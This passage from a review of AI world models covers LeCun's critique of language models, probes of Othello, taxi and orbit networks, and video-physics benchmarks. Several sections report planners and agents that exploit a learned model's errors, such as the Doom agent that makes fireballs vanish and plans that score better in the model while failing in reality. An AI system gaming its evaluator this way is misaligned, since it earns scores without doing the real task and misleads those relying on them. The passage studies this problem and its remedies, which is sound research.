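This shows that skills from ordinary games carry over into generated worlds. But training in a generated world is useful only if the skills learned there carry over to other environments, and an agent that improves in one may partly be learning that world's mistakes. *SIMA 2* leaves transfer to physical robots to future work. Genie 3 was also limited for practising how to handle objects because it accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not include it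 in their Minecraft comparison.

Dreamer 4 is better evidence that practice in a learned model can transfer, because it was tested in the real game. But its model learned from thousands of hours of that game, and nobody has comparable recordings of most situations a household robot will meet.

### Small worlds and ready-made goals

Most of these worlds are small. On a tabletop with one arm and one cup, few things can go wrong, and almost nothing acts for its own reasons. Even Minecraft, which is large, has fixed rules and a few hundred kinds of item, and a failed attempt does no harm. None of the experiments required an agent to predict how people would respond to it, which Tallinn had considered a central difficulty.

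The experimenters also supplied the goals in a convenient form. The goals were events that the game records in Dreamer 4, points or wins in MuZero, and pictures in the robot experiments. Pictures are an awkward way to state goals. Somebody has to photograph the finished job before the robot starts, and the planner tries to match everything in the model's description of the picture, including the position of the arm. A picture can't specify "anywhere on the shelf" or "without spilling". Assran and colleagues acknowledge that language would often be more natural.

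How an agent describes the world also limits the goals a user can set. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's predictions back into pictures, the general scene was right but the angle of the gripper was not fully preserved. A user who cared about that angle would have had difficulty setting it as a goal. These experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about learning how a world works, but very little about learning what people want.

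### LeCun's case against relying on language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, helped develop DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2. He believes such models are the way to human-level AI. In late 2025 he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

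His best-known argument is that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. He made it in a Paris talk described in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In earlier talks he estimated that a large language model trains on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old's eyes have delivered about the same amount, at 2 megabytes per second over about 16,000 waking hours. Yet language models have not led to a robot that can clear a table as easily as the child can.

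Equal numbers of bytes needn't contain equal amounts of knowledge, because one moment of vision is very like the next. LeCun answers that this repetition is what makes it possible to learn by prediction. He may be right, but even then the number of bytes doesn't settle anything by itself.

He also argues that a system that produces its answer one word at a time will go wrong in long answers, because each word adds a small chance of error. But language models can correct their mistakes, and the same problem affects any model that feeds its predictions back into itself. Assran and colleagues give this build-up of errors as one reason V-JEPA 2 can't plan far ahead.

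A third argument concerns what a world model should predict. LeCun thinks it is wasteful to train a network to generate every pixel, because nobody can foresee details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. He thinks the network should predict a description that leaves such details out. The comparisons with Cosmos and the speed of LeWorldModel support his view. The evidence from Dreamer 4 is mixed. It also predicts compressed codes, but those codes must keep enough detail to reconstruct the frame, and its model was still fast and accurate enough to train a policy.

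The strongest reply is that language models may be learning world models anyway. Zhu says next-word prediction can teach different things depending on the preceding text. To complete "she dropped the glass and it", a model has to predict the result of an action. To complete "the glass lay in pieces because she had", it has to infer the action from the result, and to complete "to open the jar, she", it has to choose an action. Zhu adds that training through interaction can strengthen this knowledge.

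SIMA 2 supports a version of that reply. Its designers trained a language model further on recordings of people playing games, and it could then follow instructions in games it hadn't trained on. Dreamer 4 is evidence against it, because imitation learning worked better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3, which had trained on far more data. However, the world model had also trained on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft gameplay, while Gemma 3 learned the game only from the parts in which players completed one of the tasks.

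These results don't require choosing between the two approaches. It is easy to learn from text that a glass breaks when it falls, but difficult to learn how tightly to grip it. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) about picking up a coffee mug, which depends on the shape of the mug, the motion of the hand and the contact between them. V-JEPA 2 learned enough about those things to grasp a cup in 13 of 20 trials, but the researchers still had to show it a picture of the result they wanted.

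## Experiments in which the search exploits the model's errors

In *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the game Doom. At first, the agent moved in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These tricks failed in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. Their agent could also read the model's internal memory, which made the errors easier to find.

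Their remedy was to make the copy more random. The model gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how freely it picks the less likely ones. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and counted how many steps it survived, out of a possible 2,100:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the copy | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
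| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game. Agents trained at the two lowest temperatures looked almost perfect in the copy but did slightly worse than the random agent in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the copy never fired whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn from. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made any one error harder to rely on, but too much made the copy too difficult to learn in. Researchers can't tell from scores in the copy which temperature is best, so they have to test agents in the real game.

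### A longer search that made plans worse

A planner that searches afresh for each task can also exploit a model's errors. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens with world models that other researchers had released, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which here tried 300 candidate plans in each of 30 iterations. A planner's user normally sees only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every iteration, so they could tell when the search had found a working plan and then dropped it.

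On the Wall task, an agent has to reach a target on the other side of a wall by going through a door. With DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 planning iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122. Wherever the researchers could compare a working plan with the failing one that replaced it, the failing plan had the smaller predicted distance.

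They call such plans *adversarial*, after the images researchers make by adjusting pixels until a classifier labels them "cat" with near certainty, although they look nothing like a cat.

They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The other planner, MPPI, averages all the candidates, giving more weight to those with better scores. In TwoRoom the agent again has to travel through a door, PointMaze is a simple maze, Push-T is the block-pushing task, Reacher uses an arm with two joints, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube.

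| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the end | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
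| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost at least 14 per cent of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8 per cent. So exploitation is common but not inevitable, and whether a model is safe to search can depend on the task.

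This helps explain why CEM had a reputation for being robust. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared CEM with a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest. That planner's predicted results improved while its real results didn't, but CEM showed practically no gap between the two. The comparison used PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found no losses. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) gave a third kind of planner 4, 8 or 12 updates at one decision, and it solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 problems, respectively. This decline is weak evidence because every change came from a single scene.

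One safeguard would be to detect bad plans before carrying them out. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this, measuring how often each rated a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one. Random guessing would get 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the distance between the plan's predicted final state and the nearest training example came in slightly below 0.5 on both. None of the scores did better than 0.63. The search had selected every plan because its predicted final state resembled the goal, and that state looks equally familiar whether or not the plan works.

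### The wrong labels behind the Wall result

Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions changed by only one. The model learned both rates, so its predicted positions changed half as much as they should have, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake.

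After further training on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the planner lost only 5 per cent of the problems it had solved. So the most dramatic example of exploitation came from a fault that people could fix once they knew about it. That fault doesn't explain the losses on Reacher and Cube, where Tian and colleagues report no such fault.

### Reading the actions back

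The repair works without corrected data. A small second network takes two consecutive predicted states and infers which actions would lead from the first to the second. If a plan's actions don't match the inferred ones, the planner penalizes the plan.

These models predict one state for every block of five actions, so two states can't reveal each action. Moving 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 units to the right ends in the same place as moving 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2. The network therefore infers only the sum, which is 6 in both cases. With *ĉ(a)* for the predicted cost of plan *a*, the planner minimises

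$$\hat c(a) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left\lVert g(\hat z_{t-1},\hat z_{t}) - s_t\right\rVert^2$$

where *H* is the number of blocks, *s* with subscript *t* is the planned sum for block *t*, *g* is the sum that the network infers from the predicted states before and after it, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one block of a five-block plan adds up to 10 units, but the predicted states look like the result of moving 6. If the other blocks match, the penalty before weighting is 4² / 5 = 3.2.

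The penalty only has to be larger for a bad plan than for a good one in the same problem, by enough to outweigh the difference in predicted cost, so it can work without reliably identifying bad plans. It raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube. With MPPI and JEPA-WM on Wall, it raised the rate from 0.56 to 0.94. On Reacher the rate rose only from 0.37 to 0.41, probably because the effects of turning forces on joints don't simply add up.

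The check adds between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent to the planning time, and its network trains in minutes. A bigger problem is that it can make a sound planner worse. It lowered JEPA-WM's success rate on Push-T from 0.67 to 0.52 and DINO-WM's on PointMaze from 1.00 to 0.92. A user therefore has to find out first whether the planner needs repair, by carrying out its plans after every iteration on about 50 problems.

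### Using the model as a judge

Another way to limit exploitation is to have something other than the search supply the plans. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticJEPA* on a three-level model whose upper levels set intermediate goals and whose lowest level chooses movements. In their main task, AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze. The model's original planner adjusts its actions up to 90 times to lower the predicted distance from the goal. The first 10 adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 it was 23.4. Meanwhile, the gap between real and predicted distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

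Liu and colleagues then stopped the simulation at 300 moments and carried out eight plans from each of three sources, starting from exactly the same situation. This showed how often the model gave its best score to the plan that really was best:

| Source of the plans | Model picked the best of eight | Real minus predicted distance | Real distance of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
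| Recorded movements | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Proposals from a trained network | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5 per cent of the time. The model was therefore useless for choosing among the results of long searches, but it could compare plans that no search had tuned to its errors. It was most accurate on recorded movements, but those movements gave the worst results because they came from similar starting points and did not depend on the goal.

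CriticJEPA trains a network on recordings to propose plans that suit the current goal, and the unchanged world model picks one. In AntMaze this raised the success rate from 67.6 to 78.7 per cent. The best version still searches a little, making five small adjustments to each proposal with a penalty for moving far from it. It reached 89.1 per cent with one twenty-sixth of the original computation. In a test on one of the models, increasing the number of adjustments from two to twenty lowered the success rate from 94.7 to 90.7 per cent.

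Evaluating proposals with the world model clearly helped in AntMaze, because carrying out a single proposal without this step succeeded only 44.7 per cent of the time. On Cube a single proposal succeeded every time, so the world model wasn't needed. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives some independent support. When its planner sampled from a learned set of skills, picking the best of the initial samples worked as well as repeated search, or nearly as well, on three tasks. The drawback of both methods is that a network trained on recordings is unlikely to propose a good plan unlike anything in them.

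### Older remedies and what they give up

One older remedy is to train several models and penalise plans on which they disagree. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five predictors and reached 0.61, well above the 0.39 of the planner alone but below the 0.76 of their own check. Training and running several models takes more computation, and the method can't detect an error that all the models share. This may have limited it here, since models trained on the same recordings would repeat the wrong positions.

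Disagreement is one of several ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. The planner or training method subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the estimate is high. Kearns and Singh used an early and very strict version, treating unfamiliar states as leading to a dead end. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a newer version to robots that practise in generated video, using a trained network to score how unreliable each imagined segment is. Such penalties steer the agent away from good unfamiliar actions as well as bad ones. They also depend on an estimate that rises where the model is wrong, and the failed detection scores show that such an estimate can be hard to find.

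A simpler approach is to keep plans close to the training data. Limiting every action to the range in the data raised the success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it on Cube from 0.64 to 0.61 and on TwoRoom from 0.77 to 0.70. On Cube, hardly any actions were out of range to begin with. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

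Leaving the training range can do harm, though. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) made two planners repeat each action for five steps on Push-T. CEM, which carries out an average of its best candidates, stayed almost entirely within the range and succeeded more often. The other planner carried out its best-scoring candidate, and 35 per cent of its movements left the range. The real cost of its plans was typically four times the predicted cost, and its successes fell from 52 to 34 out of 96.

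Short rollouts and frequent replanning limit the build-up of errors, but short rollouts also prevent the planner from looking far ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that had a perfect simulator but could look only five steps ahead. Its success rate on sixteen robot-arm tasks fell from 92 to 41 per cent when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp something, and in a short rollout that move gets a worse score. With the learned model and distant goals, planning once with short rollouts succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts, replanning in 30 per cent, and rollouts long enough to reach the goal in 47 per cent, so the errors of longer rollouts did less harm than the lack of foresight. The best result, 76 per cent, came from taking nearby intermediate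 goals from an expert's demonstration.

A better model wouldn't fix that problem, because the fault is in the score. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result on TwoRoom, where perfect predictions slightly lowered success. The score there measures direct distance to the goal, which leaves out the detour through the door, and the learned model's errors had sometimes compensated for this by chance.

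Replanning also helps only if the agent can recover from a bad start. Yin and colleagues found that three rounds of planning cut the failures of two models on Wall and PointMaze from 179 to 33 out of 600. On Push-T, where a bad push can leave the block in an awkward position, three rounds cut one model's failures only from 23 to 19 out of 150. Success rates with replanning can also hide exploitation of the model's errors. The usual test on Wall stops each search after ten iterations, just before the plans get worse, and allows another attempt. In this test, CEM reached a success rate of 0.88 without any repair.

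The model can also be retrained on the trajectories its planner produces. Agrawal and colleagues used a simulator to correct these trajectories and added them to the training data, but this didn't improve planning, and it requires a simulator. They had more success training on recordings altered slightly to increase the model's error as much as possible. After this training, their planner matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time.

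### From small tasks to larger ones

Most of these experiments use simulated tasks with a few moving parts, where the search often fails simply because it never tries a good plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these failures from scoring errors by giving the model a known solution to each problem the planner had failed to solve. If the model scored the solution better than every plan it was compared with, the search had missed it. Otherwise, the model's scoring was at fault.

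On Push-T, 52 of 62 failures were failures of search, as were 19 of 25 on Wall. The Wall result and that of Tian and colleagues can both be true because the two studies make different comparisons. A search can drop a working plan for an overrated one and still miss a known solution that would have scored better than both. Yin and colleagues likewise showed that a better search, with the same models and amount of computation, avoided 74 of 135 failures on small tasks. They count overrated plans that a better search avoids as failures of search too.

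The balance changed on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where all 67 failures with DINO-WM were failures of scoring. The score itself was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to what really happened, it rated a success better than a failure 94 per cent of the time, but this fell to 54 per cent when they applied it to the model's predictions. A search four times as large lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number solved went from 45 to 43 with one model and from 27 to 34 with another, neither a clear change.

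Jia and colleagues got better results without the model. For each of 168 new tasks, they averaged the movements from the 30 most similar recorded demonstrations, which solved 127 of the tasks. When the model chose one of the 30 instead, it solved at most 87. But the averages relied on knowing where the hand should finish, and without that information they solved only 13.

A further experiment kept Push-T and the planner the same and changed only the model, by storing its numbers less precisely. At full precision, wrong scoring caused 22 per cent of DINO-WM's failures. At 6 bits per number it caused 80 per cent, and at 4 bits 91 per cent. This is good evidence that whether a planner exploits the model's errors depends on the model's accuracy and not just on the task.

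Larger models don't remove the problem. Jia and colleagues also tested a billion-parameter version of V-JEPA 2, trained on recordings of real robots, in a simulated kitchen. Every failure they found there was a scoring failure. The test was easy, though, since a robot that stood still passed 69 of the 90 tasks. Alrasheed and colleagues made their predictor 81 times larger, which improved its predictions but didn't let a planner with five-step rollouts aim at more distant targets.

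The clearest evidence from larger systems comes from robot policies trained inside video generators. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, used a generator with about five billion parameters and found that it sometimes showed a successful grasp when the same movements failed in reality. Training on such scenes rewards the policy for the generator's mistakes. They started some rollouts near the difficult moment of a task, so that fewer predicted steps came before it. After a first round of training, they also updated the generator with recordings of the improved policy. The reason for such updates, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), is that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only a changed policy reaches.

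Training with a world model raised the average success rate of a policy that began with one demonstration per task from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent on a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Practising directly in those tasks, with the same number of attempts, raised it only to 44.6 per cent. An exploitable model can still be worth using if someone keeps collecting new data to correct it.

*PlayWorld* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on real robots that Tian and colleagues saw on Wall. Practice in the learned model improved the policies at first, but when it went on too long, their success in reality fell while their scores in the model kept improving. Finding when to stop takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot it takes repeated physical trials, which nobody can run where a single failure would be a disaster.

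## Tests of what networks trained to predict have learned about the world

Unlike the robot and game models in those experiments, language models and video generators are usually trained only to continue text or footage, so anything they learn about how the world works is a by-product. Researchers have tested for this learning by examining the network's internals, checking whether its answers are consistent, and seeing how it performs in unfamiliar situations.

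### An Othello board inside a network

In the board game Othello, each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Somebody who hears only the moves has to keep track of every disc's colour to know which moves are legal next. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to continue games with legal moves.

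They then trained probes that successfully read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, so they also altered the activity to represent a different board, for example with one disc changed from black to white. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves, which memory of common sequences alone would not explain.

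These probes had to be small networks because a weighted sum of the network's activity predicted the board state poorly. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The earlier probes were trained to label discs black or white, but the network represented each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. With those labels a weighted sum was enough, and the researchers could steer the network by adding and subtracting vectors. This is a very small case of ontology identification, and the first attempt still used the wrong labels, even though the board has only 64 squares and the correct state of each was known.

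The result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Different routes to the same corner

A program can make legal moves in a game without tracking the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

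A stricter test compares the continuations a network accepts after different routes. If two routes end at the same corner, a driver can continue in the same ways after either. A network that has learned the map should therefore accept the same continuations after both, and different ones after routes that end at different corners.

They tried this on Manhattan, which they represented by 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each trip became a sequence with an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west", and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next turn. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if some streets were a little longer or shorter, and another on random wandering. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it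 had ranked lowest:

| Test | Shortest routes | Varied routes | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Consistency after two routes to one corner (best is 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, detour at 1% of turns | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| Valid trips, detour at 10% of turns | 6% | 4% | 100% |
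| Valid trips, detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 51% |

Without detours, 97 per cent of the first network's directions were the true shortest path. With detours at 1 per cent of turns, about a third of its trips failed. Its training trips averaged just under 40 turns, and about a third of trips that long would include at least one detour. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. The network had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, because a shortest route never contains one.

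Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the directions from the third network. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. When they added random errors to correct directions, at the same rate as the network made them, the map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the street map.

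The same tests showed a difference between two Othello networks that had looked equally good. The network trained on artificially generated games did well and handled forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed as soon as a move was forced.

### An accurate map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the network trained on random wandering. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also fitted a formula that predicts the next intersection after a turn, and it was right for 89 per cent of the possible turns at intersections not used to fit it.

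To check that the network used this map, they changed only its internal representation of the taxi's position. The taxi was one turn from its goal, and the edit placed it at another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that was right for the false position. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of cases after an edit with a random intersection.

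The network lost track of the taxi's position because it stores the intersections in a space too small to keep them fully apart, so the signal for one partly activates others. When a trip has already been long but the taxi is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens. The signal for a wrong intersection can then exceed it, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with frequent detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. This repair requires knowing the taxi's true position. More than a quarter of the detour trips still failed, so losing track of the position may not be the network's only problem.

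The original verdict seems right for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17 per cent in the one trained on varied routes. The probe figures in the table are higher, probably because they average over positions in typical trips, which gives busy intersections more weight. The varied-routes network was as large as the wandering one, so size doesn't explain the difference between them, but data might, since the varied-routes network had about a third as much.

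Random routes show where bad turns lead as well as good ones, which recordings of competent driving rarely do. Learning the map also took a lot of data. The network trained on random routes was given 4.7 billion turns and other symbols, or almost half a million for each street, while an ordinary route planner stores the same streets as a list and handles every detour.

### Orbits with and without gravity

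Astronomers could predict the planets' positions from Kepler's ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving under Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

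They then trained it to predict forces from a small number of correct examples, which should have been enough if the network already represented masses and distances. But its force predictions were poor, and when a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

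Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked them to estimate the rest. Most of the estimates were poor. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so they were testing whether the models would recognise where a law they had surely read about applies. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well over a year old.

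Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the transformer was trained. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this ordering only roughly. Liu's team used plain numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from its own errors.

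They then varied how many past positions the network was given. With 100, a probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but the force only approximately. With two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly, but the ellipse's dimensions only approximately. So the network learned a coherent model in both cases. The model based on ellipses predicted more accurately over long periods.

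The effect of the restriction follows from the equations of motion. For a short time step Δ*t*,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where *r* is the planet's position and *a* its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions can improve on that only by working out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues thus supplied some physics themselves, because they knew that two positions were enough. Their orbits were also simpler, with the same central mass in every case.

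The choice between the two models matters once an agent can act. When a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves its old ellipse, so a curve fitted to a hundred earlier positions predicts the wrong path. A model that works out the force from the latest positions can still predict where the spacecraft will go after the engine stops.

### Physics in generated video

For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls and other simple objects. In the easiest task, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. For speeds and sizes within the training range, a large model's velocity error was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from measuring velocities in the video. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427, and neither larger models nor a hundred times as much data consistently reduced it.

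The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a generator sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction mid-screen. When the examples conflicted, colour mattered more than speed or shape, so a red square could turn into a ball if all the red objects in training had been balls.

The networks did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. When they were trained on ten times as many combinations and videos, the share of physically implausible videos they produced fell from 67 to 10 per cent. That is encouraging for generators trained on internet video, since many everyday scenes combine familiar things in new ways. But these networks had at most 456 million parameters and learned physics only from simple animations, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current products.

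Physics-IQ tests video generators on real events. Saman Motamed, Laura Culp and colleagues introduced it in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026). It uses 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator gets the start of a recording and a description of the set-up, and has to produce the next five seconds. Software compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. The second recording of each experiment shows how much two real runs differ, which sets the highest possible score. The project's page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, reports "severely limited" understanding in early generators such as Sora and Runway. They handled fluids better than solid objects, and how realistic a video looked did not indicate whether its physics was correct.

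Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that 69 of the test's 198 descriptions were unclear or wrong, and that 59 of its videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one scene, a rubber duck was supposed to sit on a table, but the video generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that played with it. Adding a hand was a reasonable guess about what happens in videos and broke no law of physics. The revised description specifies that nothing else is in the scene.

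After these corrections, five of the six generators scored higher. Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5 took the top two places. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, followed by Cosmos 3, Sora 2 and P-Video. Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. Small differences on such a test can't show which generator understands physics best.

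*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, as markedly more capable than earlier ones. But *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey, still finds a clear gap between how fluent generated videos look and how consistent their physics is. According to the survey *World Models*, generators reproduce regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour, but nothing forces them to obey physical laws. Text prompts can also hide a generator's lack of physical knowledge. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt asked for it.

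To help an agent choose an action, a video generator must show how the result depends on what the agent does, but ordinary video never shows what would have happened if someone had acted differently. World-in-World, a 2025 benchmark from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, has agents use video generators to make decisions and counts the tasks they complete. Success depended more on whether the video followed the agent's actions than on how good it looked. Further training on recordings of actions and their results also helped more than switching to a stronger generator. Generators evidently learn much of how the world looks from internet video, but their developers still have to collect data on actions.

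### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar world

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks were each trained on millions of examples from one small world. Other benchmarks put a system in an unfamiliar world and test what it learns by exploring. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of small grid worlds with hidden rules. A person or an AI first explores freely, then may have to fill in a missing part of a sequence, plan how to reach a given result, or notice that a rule has changed. People did better than the leading language models of 2025.

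ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 game-like worlds without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it tests whether agents can adapt to new environments as they go along. Scores compare the number of actions an agent takes with the number people take, so an agent that succeeds but needs many more actions scores low. The blogger ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent on games that are not public, against a human baseline of 100 per cent.

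By the end of July, a system called Tycho had scored 100 per cent on the public demonstration games, at a cost of $2,986. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a language model that can also process images plays each game. It can have another component write the game's rules as a program, which Tycho tries to disprove before using it to plan. Another entry, Retrodict, requires any proposed rule to reproduce everything observed so far before the agent makes more moves.

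These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the spring, because developers can study the public games and adapt their systems to them. Still, a perfect score is good evidence that language models can work out unfamiliar rules. They may have done poorly earlier largely because they lacked a good procedure for forming and testing hypotheses. Tycho's world model is explicit, so people can run it and correct it. But like the program in Aguilar Martín's war game, it may lack a rule that hasn't come up yet.

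### Language models as the prediction function

A language model can also make the predictions itself. In 2024 researchers at Ohio State University introduced WebDreamer, which does this for tasks on websites. For each promising click, the model describes in words what would probably happen next and rates how far that would advance the task, and the agent takes the click with the best rating. This worked better than having a model choose clicks directly, but slightly worse than a search that tried clicks on the real site and went back to try others. Predictions are most useful when a mistake would be serious and can't be undone, such as sending a payment.

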